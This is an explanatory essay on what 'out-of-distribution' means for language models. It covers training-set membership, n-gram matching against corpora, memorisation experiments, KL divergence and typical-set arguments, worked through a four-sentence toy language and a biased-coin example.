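# What "out-of-distribution" means for a language model

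## Why the term is clear for a classifier and unclear for a language model

In machine learning, an input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. A distribution here is a process that produces items with certain probabilities, such as a hospital scanner producing X-ray images or the world's writers producing web pages. The term serves mostly as a warning that, because developers measure a model's accuracy on data that resemble its training data, the result is a much weaker reason to trust the model on other kinds of data.

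Researchers now apply the same warning to language models, the programs behind chatbots that predict how a text continues. The forum writer eggsyntax doubted that it means anything for them. The meaning is clear for an image classifier trained on pictures of dog breeds and then shown a cat, which it cannot identify. It is also clear for a model fitted to a function at values of x above 0 and then queried below 0. But a language model already has every token, the word or part of a word in which it reads text, in its vocabulary. (A few tokens hardly ever occur in training text, and models can behave oddly on those.) So anything unfamiliar would have to lie in how the tokens follow one another, and eggsyntax had trouble applying the term to that. Eggsyntax defined a "fnurzle" as an object that is pink, round, made of glass, noisy, 2.5 inches in diameter, corrugated and sparkly, and asked a model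 what would happen if someone let go of one in a living room. Almost certainly nobody had written that question before. The model replied that the fnurzle would likely shatter on the floor, possibly with some noise, and that the pieces might scatter.

That is a good answer, and readers who suspect the question was not new enough can make it more unusual by adding adjectives. The blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, observes that models now also handle completely new phrasings and misspellings correctly, and concludes that "out of distribution" should be a matter of degree. Eggsyntax could think of inputs that felt out of distribution, such as 1,700 repetitions of the word "transom" followed by a question mark, or the garbled strings that attackers compute to get past a model's safeguards. Eggsyntax left open whether ordinary language ever qualifies, though one reply proposed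 reserving the term for unusual inputs that lead to unreasonable outputs.

### What settles the matter for a classifier

Inputs can be out of distribution for a classifier in two ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whether the classifier's labels still apply. Under a *covariate shift*, the inputs look different but the labels still apply, as when a classifier of animal photographs is given cartoons of the same animals. Under a *semantic shift*, the inputs belong to a new class, so no label the classifier can give is correct, as when a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" is given an airplane.

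The cat among the dog breeds is a clear example because it is a semantic shift. Anyone can read the list of labels and see that "cat" is missing, without estimating how probable the photograph is. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most research on detecting such inputs treats "out-of-distribution" as something close to "out-of-label", although the formal definition leaves each application to specify what "distribution" means. For a game-playing system, the survey recommends counting any change in the environment as out-of-distribution.

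The example of the fitted function depends on the support of the training data, which is everything the distribution gives a probability above zero. The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = |x| agree at every positive x and disagree at every negative one, so they can't be told apart using data from above 0, however much there is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, makes the general point that perfect behaviour on the training support need not constrain behaviour anywhere else. Here too, anyone who knows how the developer collected the data can tell where the boundary is.

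Even for classifiers, a clear definition does not make detection easy. Li and colleagues trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by measuring how far the network's internal features for them were from those for the training classes. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing, the method scored 0.537. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that distinguish them. Li and colleagues also warn that a rare input is not necessarily out-of-distribution. If the training data include dogs, a very odd-looking dog can be rare and still belong to the training distribution. With classes such as dogs and airplanes, a person can at least check the result against the list of labels.

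Language models trained for one narrow task keep some of this clarity. *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes a detection method for text, gives a cooking recipe as an example of an out-of-distribution input for a model trained to summarise news articles. But a general-purpose model's training text includes news, recipes, and very likely news articles about recipes. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between inside and outside the distribution as having become blurry for models trained on web-scale text. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) write in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* that for complex real-world data, "even defining what is out-of-distribution is not obvious".

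Experimenters can avoid this problem by training a model small enough that they know its training text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-4 that presumably contains no typos. The experimenters split the text into single characters so that a misspelling would not also change how the text divided into tokens. They then put one typo in each of a chosen percentage of the words, without changing any word's length. A model trained from scratch on the clean stories would have seen essentially no typos, so the altered text is out-of-distribution for it by construction. A model trained on the web would have seen many, so whether a misspelled sentence is out-of-distribution depends on the model's training text and can't be determined from the sentence alone.

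### How a language model assigns probability to text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Even an invented word such as "fnurzle" fits this format, because the software that prepares the text splits it into shorter pieces that are in the vocabulary. In a forum essay that treats text generation as a dynamical system, Jan K calls such a sequence a *trajectory*, a path that grows one token at a time.

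Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over token sequences. It would be hopeless to store a probability for each whole sequence, so models use the chain rule of probability. For a sequence of H tokens,

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_H) = \prod_{t=1}^{H} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The tokens to the right of the bar are the *prefix*, which is every token before position t. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the rule with the two-word text "The best". Its example model gives "The" a probability of 0.04 as an opening, "best" 0.13 after "The", and the special token that marks the end of a text 0.22 after that. The product, about 0.0011, is the probability of the whole text. The factoring is exact, because any distribution over finite texts can be written in this form. The model is approximate because it has to estimate each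 factor from data and can use at most the last k tokens of the prefix, where k is its context length.

Training works on the factors. The model receives a prefix of a real text and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that the token which actually came next gets more probability. It then does the same with the prefix one token longer. The prefix always comes from the real text, even where the model would have guessed wrong, a practice known as *teacher forcing*. Over a training set of D tokens, the quantity that training reduces is the *cross-entropy loss*,

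$$L = -\frac{1}{D} \sum \log_2 q(\text{next token} \mid \text{prefix}),$$

where q is the model's probability and the sum runs over all D positions. The loss is the model's average surprise, in bits, at the true next token.

A language model gives some probability to every text, even gibberish, so out-of-distribution text cannot be defined as text with zero probability. One reason, which Cotterell and colleagues point out, is that a single zero on a training sequence would make the loss infinite, while nothing in the loss directly penalises probability placed on sequences outside the training set. Regardless of training, the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities cannot produce an exact zero.

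At each step, a language model is a classifier whose input is the prefix and whose labels are the tokens in its vocabulary. The correct next token is always one of those labels, so the check that identified the cat among the dogs doesn't work here. Whatever makes an input out-of-distribution must be in the prefix, and there are very many possible prefixes. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context length of 1,024, which allows roughly 10^4,814 different full-length contexts. A training set can contain only a tiny fraction of them, so almost every long prefix a model receives is new. Some new prefixes are also closer to the training data than others, because sequences can overlap, begin alike or share a structure. For that reason, Jan K calls the meaning of "out of distribution" for such a system "highly non-obvious".

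### Three things that "the distribution" can mean

Some of the confusion comes from the word "distribution" itself, which people use for three different objects.

One is the *source*, or training distribution, which is the process, with its probabilities, that produced the training text. Nobody can write this process down for natural language. Another is the source's *support*, the set of all sequences the source could produce, however rarely. The last is the *training set*, the collection of n sequences actually gathered. These are easy to confuse. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) introduces a data distribution as "the arrangement of data values in a dataset", which fits a training set, and soon afterwards discusses probability distributions that algorithms estimate from samples, which fits a source.

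Whether a sentence is out-of-distribution depends on whether "distribution" refers to the training set, the source it was sampled from, or the support of that source. A sentence can be missing from the training set and still be ordinary for the source. A sentence can also lie within the support, meaning it has nonzero probability under the source, but be so improbable that no one will ever see it.

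A difference in distribution is a difference between two processes, but people usually want to apply the term "out-of-distribution" to a single prompt. A single prompt does not reveal which process produced it. For example, "the cat sat" could come from a children's book or from a machine that prints random words. Calling that prompt out-of-distribution requires an additional rule, which the definition does not supply. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the difference-in-distribution definition and replace it with four narrower types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They worry that researchers may believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when the progress holds only for one type.

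### A training set of four sentences

A miniature language makes these distinctions concrete. Suppose that the vocabulary has six words (*the*, *a*, *cat*, *dog*, *sat*, *ran*), that each word is one token, and that every text is three words long. The training set is:

- the cat sat
- the cat ran
- the dog sat
- a dog ran

Six words can form 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 three-word strings. Only 8 are grammatical, because a sentence must be an article, a noun and a verb in that order, and there are two of each. The training set contains 4 of the 8.

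Merging the opening words that the sentences share gives a *prefix tree*. The fractions below show how often each word followed its prefix in the training set.

```
(start)
├── the (3/4)
│   ├── cat (2/3)
│   │   ├── sat (1/2)
│   │   └── ran (1/2)
│   └── dog (1/3)
│       └── sat (1/1)
└── a (1/4)
    └── dog (1/1)
        └── ran (1/1)
```

The four sentences have 12 token positions, but the tree has only 9 nodes below the root because three sentences share the node "the" and two of those also share "the cat". The chain rule multiplies the probabilities along a sentence's path down the tree, so "the cat sat" has probability 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4.

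Now take three strings that are not in the training set, although every word in them is.

| Test string | Longest prefix found in the tree | Grammatical? |
|---|---|---|
| the dog ran | the dog | yes |
| a cat sat | a | yes |
| sat the a | none | no |

"The dog ran" follows the tree for two words and leaves it at the third, because the only training sentence that begins "the dog" ends in "sat". "A cat sat" leaves the tree at its second word. No training sentence begins "a cat", so the tree doesn't show what comes next. "Sat the a" is off the tree from its first word, because no training sentence begins with "sat".

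A program that only counted, and used the fractions in the tree as its probabilities, would give all three strings a probability of zero. Its training loss would still be low. It gives each of the four training sentences a probability of 1/4, which is a loss of 2 bits per sentence, or 8 bits over 12 tokens, about 0.67 bits per token. A model that has learned the pattern "article, noun, verb" and chooses each word by a fair coin flip gives each of the 8 grammatical sentences a probability of 1/8, so its training loss is higher, at 1 bit per token. But on "the dog ran", the counting program's loss is infinite, while the other model's is 3 bits, the same as on any training sentence.

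Which of the two has the distribution right depends on the source, which can't be determined from four sentences. If the source flips coins, half of the new sentences it produces will be missing from the training set even though the distribution hasn't shifted, and "a cat sat" is as likely as "the cat sat". But the same four sentences could have come from a writer who never puts "a" before "cat", in which case "a cat sat" is outside the support, just as "sat the a" is. With real text, even "sat the a" is hard to rule out, since a grammar book might print it as an example of a mistake.

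So whether a string counts as out-of-distribution depends on what one compares it with, and people who use the term of language models have at least five different comparisons in mind:

1. An input is out of distribution if the training set does not contain it.
2. An input is out of distribution if the source would rarely produce it, whether or not the training set happens to contain it.
3. An input is out of distribution if it breaks the patterns that the model has learned, such as the order of article, noun and verb.
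4. A model leaves its distribution by writing, because its own output becomes the prefix for its next prediction and can drift away from the real text on which it trained.
5. The answer depends on the stage of training, because the later stages that shape a model's behaviour use different and narrower data than the first.

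## First view: an input is out of distribution if the training text does not contain it

The simplest test is whether the input appears in the training set. In the miniature language, "the cat sat" appears there and "the dog ran" does not, so only "the dog ran" is out of distribution. It doesn't matter how likely the source is to produce a sentence or whether the sentence is grammatical.

This view looks wrong as a full account of the term, because models answer questions that nobody has asked before, like the one about the fnurzle. But a program can check exactly whether the training text contains an input, and much practical work relies on this test.

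### The case for comparing strings

Checking whether a text occurs in a corpus requires the corpus and a search program, and anyone who repeats the search gets the same answer. The check doesn't require estimating how probable the text is or judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Whether a training set contains a particular text can matter in court as well as in research. *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025) gives the example of a writer named Paul, who prompts a model with the first half of an article he published and gets the second half back word for word. Paul sues, and the developer hands over 10 trillion tokens of training data. Someone then has to decide what counts as finding the article in that data. Data-transparency policies, the removal of duplicates from training data, and tests for *contamination* depend on the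 same decision. Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions have leaked into the training set, so a good score may only reflect recall.

Research on memorisation best shows the appeal of this approach. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) took three models whose training data are public, sampled 10,000 outputs in each of several settings, and searched the full training corpus for every output. A match shows directly that the text is in the corpus. The alternative is to infer from a model's loss whether a text was in its training data, but this usually needs calibration, and researchers dispute how reliable it is.

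A search for exact copies is too strict for most of these purposes, since changing one comma in Paul's article would defeat it. Researchers therefore look for shared runs of consecutive tokens, usually called *n-grams*. Because n already stands for the number of training sequences, let m be the length of a run. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) defines a sequence as a member of the training set if it shares at least one run of m tokens with some training sequence. When m is the length of the whole sequence, this is exact containment, and a smaller m makes it easier for a sequence to count as a member. "The dog ran" is a non-member of the four-sentence training set at m = 3 and a member at m = 2, because the training set contains both "the dog" and "dog ran" but not the whole sequence.

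Developers have chosen different thresholds. OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4 for contamination, while Meta looked for shared runs of 8 tokens for Llama 3. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) discarded a training document if at least 80% of its runs of length 13 occurred in the evaluation data. That rule removed 0.6% of the documents in the Pile, a public corpus of web pages, books, code and email.

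Whether the training text contains a passage is also relevant to whether a model can continue it. Infini-gram, the search engine that paper introduces, can act as a crude language model. To predict the next token, it finds the longest stretch of immediately preceding text that occurs in the corpus and checks which tokens followed it there. On human-written text, this lookup gave the true next token a probability above one half 47% of the time. When the matching stretch was at least 15 tokens long, it did so more than 75% of the time.

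### How far a new text follows the training set

A new text will usually follow the training set's prefix tree for a few tokens and then leave it. Information theory gives an estimate of the depth at which this happens.

Suppose that the source has an entropy rate of h bits per token. A typical sequence then gives up about h bits with each token, so the probability of its first ℓ tokens is about 2^(−hℓ). If the training set holds n sequences drawn independently from the same source, the expected number that begin with those same ℓ tokens is n · 2^(−hℓ). This number is large for small ℓ, and each further token divides it by 2^h. It reaches 1 when

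$$n \cdot 2^{-h\ell} = 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \ell = \frac{\log_2 n}{h}.$$

Beyond that depth, the new sequence is probably on its own.

We can check this estimate on the miniature language. A source that chooses each word by a coin flip has h = 1, and the training set has n = 4 sentences, so a new sentence should leave the tree after about log₂(4)/1 = 2 words. "The dog ran" leaves after two words and "a cat sat" after one.

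A round figure closer to real text is h = 3 bits per token, the uncertainty of a writer who picks each token from eight equally likely options. With a billion training sequences, log₂(n) is about 29.9, so a new sequence stops matching any of them after about 10 tokens. At 15 tokens, the expected number of training sequences that still match is about 1 in 35,000. Making the training set a thousand times larger adds only log₂(1,000)/3, or about 3.3 tokens. The *missing mass*, the chance that the source's next sequence is not in the training set, is therefore close to 1 for sequences much longer than 10 to 13 tokens.

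Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv proved a result of this form in 1989, for matches between a source's output and a long stretch of its own past. Donald Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss strengthened it in 1993, from holding with high probability to holding for almost every sequence. Computer scientists have similar theorems for *tries*, or prefix trees, built from independent sequences, provided that the influence of a source's past output on its later output fades quickly enough.

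Half of the result can be proved without a limit theorem. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, assume that no token has a probability above q, whatever comes before it. A new run of m tokens then has a chance of at most q^m of matching any particular run in the corpus. A corpus of D tokens contains at most D runs of that length, so the chance that the new run occurs anywhere in it is at most D · q^m.

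Some tokens are almost certain given what precedes them, such as the second half of a long word, so Merrill and colleagues assume only that 90% of the tokens in a run carry at least 1.8 bits each. The rest may carry none. Even then, nearly every run longer than about 23 tokens in new text should be absent from the Pile, which has 334 billion tokens under the tokenization they used. They describe the 90% assumption as "possibly strong".

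The estimate depends mainly on three assumptions, and real text violates all of them to some extent. One is that the source is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not drift, but people constantly start writing about new things. Another is that the rate h already applies to the first few tokens, but the opening of a text is harder to predict than the middle because there is less preceding text to predict it from. Both violations make real matches shorter than the formula predicts.

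The remaining assumption is that the new sequence is independent of the training sequences. It fails when people copy text, which has the opposite effect and makes matches longer. When someone pastes a software licence into a file, the tokens after the first few add almost no information, and the match can continue for hundreds of tokens. The same is true of a famous quotation or a website's standard footer.

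The formula also covers only openings. A new text can much more easily share a passage from anywhere in a training document, because the passage may start at any of D positions instead of n. The corresponding estimate is log₂(D)/h. For a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, this is 13.3 tokens, compared with 10 for openings. Copying makes the gap far wider. An email that begins with a personal greeting and then quotes the Apache software licence stops matching the prefix tree almost immediately, yet most of its text may be in the corpus thousands of times.

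### What searches of real corpora find

Three tools now make it practical to search trillions of tokens for runs of any length. All three look for passages anywhere in the corpus, so the estimate to compare their results with is log₂(D)/h.

Infini-gram relies on a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Texts that begin alike sit next to each other in the list, as words do in a dictionary. A program can therefore find the longest match for a passage by looking up where the passage would go in the list and comparing it with the entries on either side. Liu and colleagues built such indexes for corpora that total 5 trillion tokens, and counting how often a passage occurs takes about 20 milliseconds. Merrill and colleagues' tool, Rusty-DAWG, converts the corpus into a network of states. It reads a new text one token at a time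 and tracks the longest match that ends at the current token. It needs about four times as much storage as a suffix array, but its search time doesn't grow with the corpus.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used an extended version of infini-gram to trace a chatbot's answers to its training data while the user waits. The system searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents for every stretch of the answer that occurs there verbatim and is not part of a longer match. It keeps the stretches made up of the rarest tokens and displays documents that contain them. In one example, a line of arithmetic from a model's solution to a competition mathematics problem appeared word for word in the post-training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating such a match as the cause of the output.

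Barmina and colleagues reimplemented the OLMoTrace procedure so that it could handle large batches, which makes average lengths available for it too.

| Corpus and size | Text compared with it | Match length in tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, 334 billion tokens | Human text written after the Pile | mean 4.7, longest 66 | Merrill and colleagues |
| The Pile, 334 billion tokens | The Pile's own validation text | mean 29.9, longest 1,000 | Merrill and colleagues |
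| The Pile, 334 billion tokens | Unprompted output of a 12-billion-parameter model | mean 6.2, longest 376 | Merrill and colleagues |
| The Pile after decontamination, 360 billion tokens | The Pile's own validation text | median 6, mean 8.1 | Liu and colleagues |
| Three corpora, 7 billion to 6 trillion tokens | Model output after an ordinary sentence | longest match per output, 13 to 18 on average | Barmina and colleagues |
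| The same three corpora | Model output after the opening of a training document | longest match per output, 25 to 32 on average | Barmina and colleagues |

The last two rows are not directly comparable with the others. Merrill and colleagues averaged the match lengths measured at every token, while Barmina and colleagues took the longest match in each output of up to 256 tokens, which is bound to be longer than the average match.

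For new human writing, the formula predicts matches that are too long. With 334 billion tokens and h = 3, it predicts an average of 12.8 tokens, but the measured average is 4.7. This is probably because h measures the information in a token that follows a long context. The first tokens of a match have no such context within the match, so they carry far more than 3 bits each. The base-2 logarithm of 334 billion is about 38, so an average match of 4.7 tokens implies about 8 bits per token. The formula is therefore probably better at predicting how slowly matches lengthen as the corpus grows than how long they are.

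Copied documents increase the overlap between the Pile's validation text and its training text. The validation documents are supposed to be new, but 2.4% of the 1,000-token documents that Merrill and colleagues sampled occurred in full in the training set, and a quarter shared a run of 50 tokens with it. The fully copied documents alone contribute about 12 tokens to the average match length of 29.9 tokens, because a match that lasts for a whole document has an average length of about 500. Text written after the Pile's cut-off does not have this extra overlap. In it, 5% of two-token runs, 98% of ten-token runs and essentially all 100-token runs were new to the corpus.

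The longest copies in the models' output are also mostly boilerplate. One 64-token run in the sampled text was the start of the Apache licence, which occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile, and another was a list of Linux sound libraries, which occurs 213,000 times. Barmina and colleagues likewise found that their models reproduced mainly licences, code and templates when given no prompt or only a single common word.

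Many short inputs, however, do appear in training text. Barmina and colleagues wanted prompts that the training data did not contain, so they searched it for 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers. They discarded 358 that occurred whole in Common Pile, a corpus of 464 billion tokens. They found 826 in Dolma 3, which has about 6 trillion. The two corpora differ in content as well as size, so the increase can't all be due to scale. But several hundred ordinary sentences that are out of distribution for Common Pile are in distribution for Dolma 3.

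Exact matching is also easy to break. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on windows of 7 tokens, but it fell far behind once the windows exceeded 15, because each renamed variable split a match in two. Renaming a variable does not change what a program does, so a reader would call the two versions the same code.

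### Models that recite text missing from their training set

If membership in the training set were what mattered, removing a text from the set should stop a model from reciting it. In their study of verbatim completion, Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting text from the training set and retraining from scratch.

The researchers trained models with the GPT-2 design on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of each training document and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters reproduced the next 25 tokens for 151,598 documents. The researchers then removed these 50-token sequences from the training data, trained a new model on what remained, and gave it the same prompts.

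How much they removed depended on the filter. The weakest deleted only exact copies of the 50 tokens. The stronger ones slid a 50-token window over the data and deleted it wherever it shared a run of m tokens with any of the sequences. The results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model were:

| Run length m that triggers deletion | Training tokens kept | Deleted sequences the new model still completed |
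|---|---|---|
| 50 (exact copies only) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 69% | 1.1% |

A model trained without any exact copy of these sequences could still complete two in five of them. Even with the strictest filter, which removed almost a third of the training data, the model could complete more than 1,600. The pattern was similar for models from about 300 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and for sequences of 100 tokens, 43% of which models could still complete after exact filtering. When Liu and colleagues repeated the exact-filter training five times, each new model completed between 60,000 and 66,000 sequences, but only about 34,000 were common to all five. For many sequences, whether a model completes them evidently depends on chance, but the overall rate does not.

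Under the exact filter, many of these sequences were near-copies of text still in the data. One was the opening of the Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" inserted after "all men". Deleting that variant leaves copies with the usual wording in the data. Others came from websites that print the same template around a different name on each page. For a few randomly chosen sequences, Liu and colleagues ran a compute-intensive search for texts within 20 token edits and found near-duplicates every time.

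Under the five-token filter, the survivors were mostly predictable patterns, such as the alphabet separated by dashes, the ten times table, or a list of consecutive dates. A model can continue such a list without having seen it. Liu and colleagues found no case of what they call creative generalization, which is somewhat reassuring for defenders of string matching. A person would explain most of the failures by pointing to some very similar text. But the failures also show that no value of m works in every case. With a large m, the filter misses near-copies, and with a small m, it deletes a lot of unrelated text while the counting patterns still survive.

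In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to teach a model a passage without ever showing it a long run of consecutive tokens from that passage. They chose passages of about 250 tokens that the models were very unlikely to have seen, including part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They made 2,000 damaged copies of each passage, fine-tuned existing models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on the copies, and prompted the models with the first part of the original.

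They damaged the copies in several ways:

- They kept one chunk of the passage and replaced everything else with random tokens. This mostly failed with chunks of 25 tokens, and only some models succeeded with chunks of 100.
- They replaced individual tokens throughout the passage with random ones. This worked very well. Even the smallest model completed a passage verbatim after training on copies in which each token had a 50% chance of replacement.
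- They switched letters at random between upper and lower case, which leaves a text readable but changes nearly all of its tokens. This generally worked too, if one ignores case when comparing the result with the original.

Combining random tokens with switched letters made it harder for the models to complete the original text, but the larger ones often still did. With random replacement, the overlap between the damaged copies and the original easily fell to zero for runs of six tokens or more. With switched letters, it was close to zero for runs of about four or more. Liu and colleagues counted a completion as a success if it was more than 90% similar to the original, and some models reached that threshold after a few training steps of 32 copies each.

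One could reply that the training data did contain the passage in a disguised form, since the random tokens cancel out when averaged over 2,000 copies and the real ones remain. Liu and colleagues would agree. They argue that the problem is less the measure of distance between two strings than a definition of membership that ignores the other information available to the training algorithm. They also say that they could not produce the effect with natural data. For an ordinary corpus, word-for-word completion of a long and distinctive passage therefore remains good evidence that the passage, or something very like it, was in the training set, though it does not establish membership for any particular m. Larger models did better in this experiment, so the overlap a model needs is likely to shrink as models grow.

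### Why almost every long input counts as new

This view lets us answer some questions definitely, such as whether a benchmark question leaked, whether a model copied its answer, or whether a given document went into the training set. Each answer depends on the corpus, the way text is split into tokens, and the choice of m. People can check each other's work if they state all three.

This view is a poor account of which inputs are unfamiliar to a model. If containment must be exact, every input longer than a few sentences is out of distribution unless it is copied, including an email to a colleague and a question about a recipe. For an input of 100 tokens with h = 3, a new sequence would typically have an exact match in the training set only if n were about 2^300, or 10^90. No training set will come near that size, and 100 tokens is a short prompt.

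Lowering m doesn't solve the problem. In the human writing that Merrill and colleagues checked against the Pile, 2% of ten-token runs were already in the corpus. A document of 1,000 tokens has 991 such runs, so about 20 of them would be in the corpus on average, although they tend to cluster. If one shared run is enough for membership, many new documents of that length would be members at m = 10. Changing m can therefore move the same document from almost certainly out of distribution to quite possibly in, even though m doesn't measure whether a model can handle the document.

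Including a text in the training set can also make little difference to a model's loss on it. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts 2026) describes an experiment by Jing Huang in which a 7-billion-parameter model was trained once on an inserted text during continued training. Its loss on that text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then drifted back to between 2.50 and 2.55, while a comparison run without the insertion stayed near 2.74. The loss ended up less than a tenth lower, even though the text had moved from outside the distribution to inside it by the standard of exact containment.

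## Second view: an input is out of distribution if its source would rarely produce it

Statisticians treat the training set as a sample from a source. A developer can trust a test result to hold for new text if that text comes from the same source as the test text. If a model's loss on held-out text is 3 bits per token, its average loss on further text from that source should be about the same, whether or not the training set contains any of it. So "the dog ran" is fully in distribution if its source picks words by flipping coins, even if the sentence never appears in the training set.

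Under this view, text in the training set can also be out of distribution. If a web crawler once saved a corrupted file as a page, that page is in the training set, but the source would rarely produce anything like it again.

Statisticians have a standard measure of how far apart two sources are. Turning it into a rule for a single input is much harder.

### Measuring the distance between two bodies of text

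The measure is the *KL divergence*. For two sources p and q, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where the sum runs over all sequences x. This is the average extra surprise, in bits, of a model whose probabilities match q when the text actually comes from p. It is zero only if the two sources are identical.

Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence depends on the direction. In the miniature language, let p be the coin-flipping source and q the program that only counts. Each of the four sentences that q can produce has a probability of 1/4 under q and 1/8 under p, so KL(q‖p) is log₂(2), or 1 bit per sentence. KL(p‖q) is infinite because p can produce sentences that have probability 0 under q. The counting program's loss on "the dog ran" was infinite because that sentence also has probability 0 under q.

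A language model's expected loss per token on text from the source is the entropy rate h plus the KL divergence per token from the source to the model. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) note in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the entropy is constant, so training lowers the expected loss by reducing the KL divergence, which brings the model closer to the source.

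To compare two real bodies of text, such as news and recipes, we can train a model on each and run both models on fresh news. Suppose the news model has a loss of 3.0 bits per token and the recipe model has a loss of 4.2. The divergence from news to recipes is then roughly 1.2 bits per token. Ten tokens of news would provide 12 bits of evidence on average, or odds of about 4,000 to 1, that they came from the news source rather than the recipe source. Three tokens would provide only 3.6 bits, or odds of about 12 to 1. A page of text is therefore usually much stronger evidence of its source than a few words like "the cat sat".

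### Why a threshold on probability fails

That comparison needs a second source, and someone faced with one odd prompt rarely knows what that source would be. A shortcut is to reject any input whose probability under the training source is below some threshold. The true probability is unknown, so we have to use the model's own probability instead. Christopher Bishop proposed a rule of this kind for neural networks in 1994.

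One problem is that every long text is improbable. At 3 bits per token, an ordinary text of 100 tokens has a probability of only about 2^(−300). Ten tokens picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary carry about 16 bits each, so together they have a far higher probability, about 2^(−160). A probability threshold low enough to accept the ordinary text would also accept this gibberish. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) tried raw sentence probability as a score and found it highly sensitive to length. They mostly used *perplexity* instead, which is 2 raised to the average surprise per token.

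Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length but not of entropy, since some kinds of text are inherently harder to predict than others. If each character of a password is chosen uniformly at random from 64 symbols, even a perfect model of the source would assign 6 bits of surprise to each character. With each character as a token, a limit of 5 bits per token would reject a list of such passwords, even if technical manuals in the training data contain such lists and they are therefore in distribution.

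The remaining problem is that a threshold never rejects an input for being too probable, even though the source almost never produces some very probable inputs.

### All heads: the likeliest sequence and an atypical one

If a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and is tossed 100 times, the most likely single sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. But anyone who sees 100 heads should be surprised, since it happens only about once in 38,000 attempts. The expected result is about 90 heads and 10 tails.

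| Tails in 100 tosses | Surprise per toss (bits) | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Probability of getting that many tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 2.7 × 10^(−5) | 1 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 0.311 | 4.5 × 10^(−10) | 75 million | 3.4% |
| 10 | 0.469 | 7.6 × 10^(−15) | 17 trillion | 13.2% |
| 20 | 0.786 | 2.2 × 10^(−24) | 5.4 × 10^20 | 0.1% |

The all-heads sequence is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 10 tails. But there are 17 trillion sequences with 10 tails, so getting 10 tails is far more probable than getting none.

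The entropy rate of this coin is 0.469 bits per toss, which is exactly the surprise per toss of a sequence with 10 tails. This leads to the definition of the *typical set*. For a source with entropy rate h and a small tolerance ε, it contains every sequence of length H for which

$$\left| -\frac{1}{H}\log_2 p(x_1, \dots, x_H) - h \right| \le \varepsilon.$$

A sequence is typical if its average surprise is within ε of the entropy rate. With ε = 0.16, the typical set of the coin contains every sequence with 5 to 15 tails. These sequences make up less than a trillionth of all possible sequences but have 94% of the total probability. The all-heads sequence is atypical because its average surprise is 0.317 bits per toss below the entropy rate.

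The *asymptotic equipartition property* is the theorem that, for any fixed ε, the typical set's total probability approaches 100% as sequences get longer. The simplest version covers independent tosses like these. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) generalises it to the perplexity of text that a language model generates.

A better rule for single inputs, based on the typical set, is to reject those whose average surprise is too far above or below the entropy rate.

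### Seventeen hundred transoms

The string that eggsyntax suggested as intuitively out of distribution, "transom" repeated 1,700 times and then a question mark, is like a series of coin flips that all land heads. After a few repetitions, a language model can predict the next "transom" almost with certainty. Suppose the word is one token, the first ten repetitions carry 5 bits each, the rest carry 0.01 bits each, and the question mark carries 15. The whole string then has a surprise of about 82 bits, or about 0.05 bits per token. An ordinary 30-token sentence has a higher total, at 90 bits.

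So a probability threshold would accept the transoms, with or without a correction for length. Arora and colleagues observed the same weakness on *challenge* datasets, which researchers build to expose faults in language systems. Repetition easily defeated detectors based on a language model because it raised the probability of a text so much. A typicality rule would do better here, because 0.05 bits per token is far from 3.

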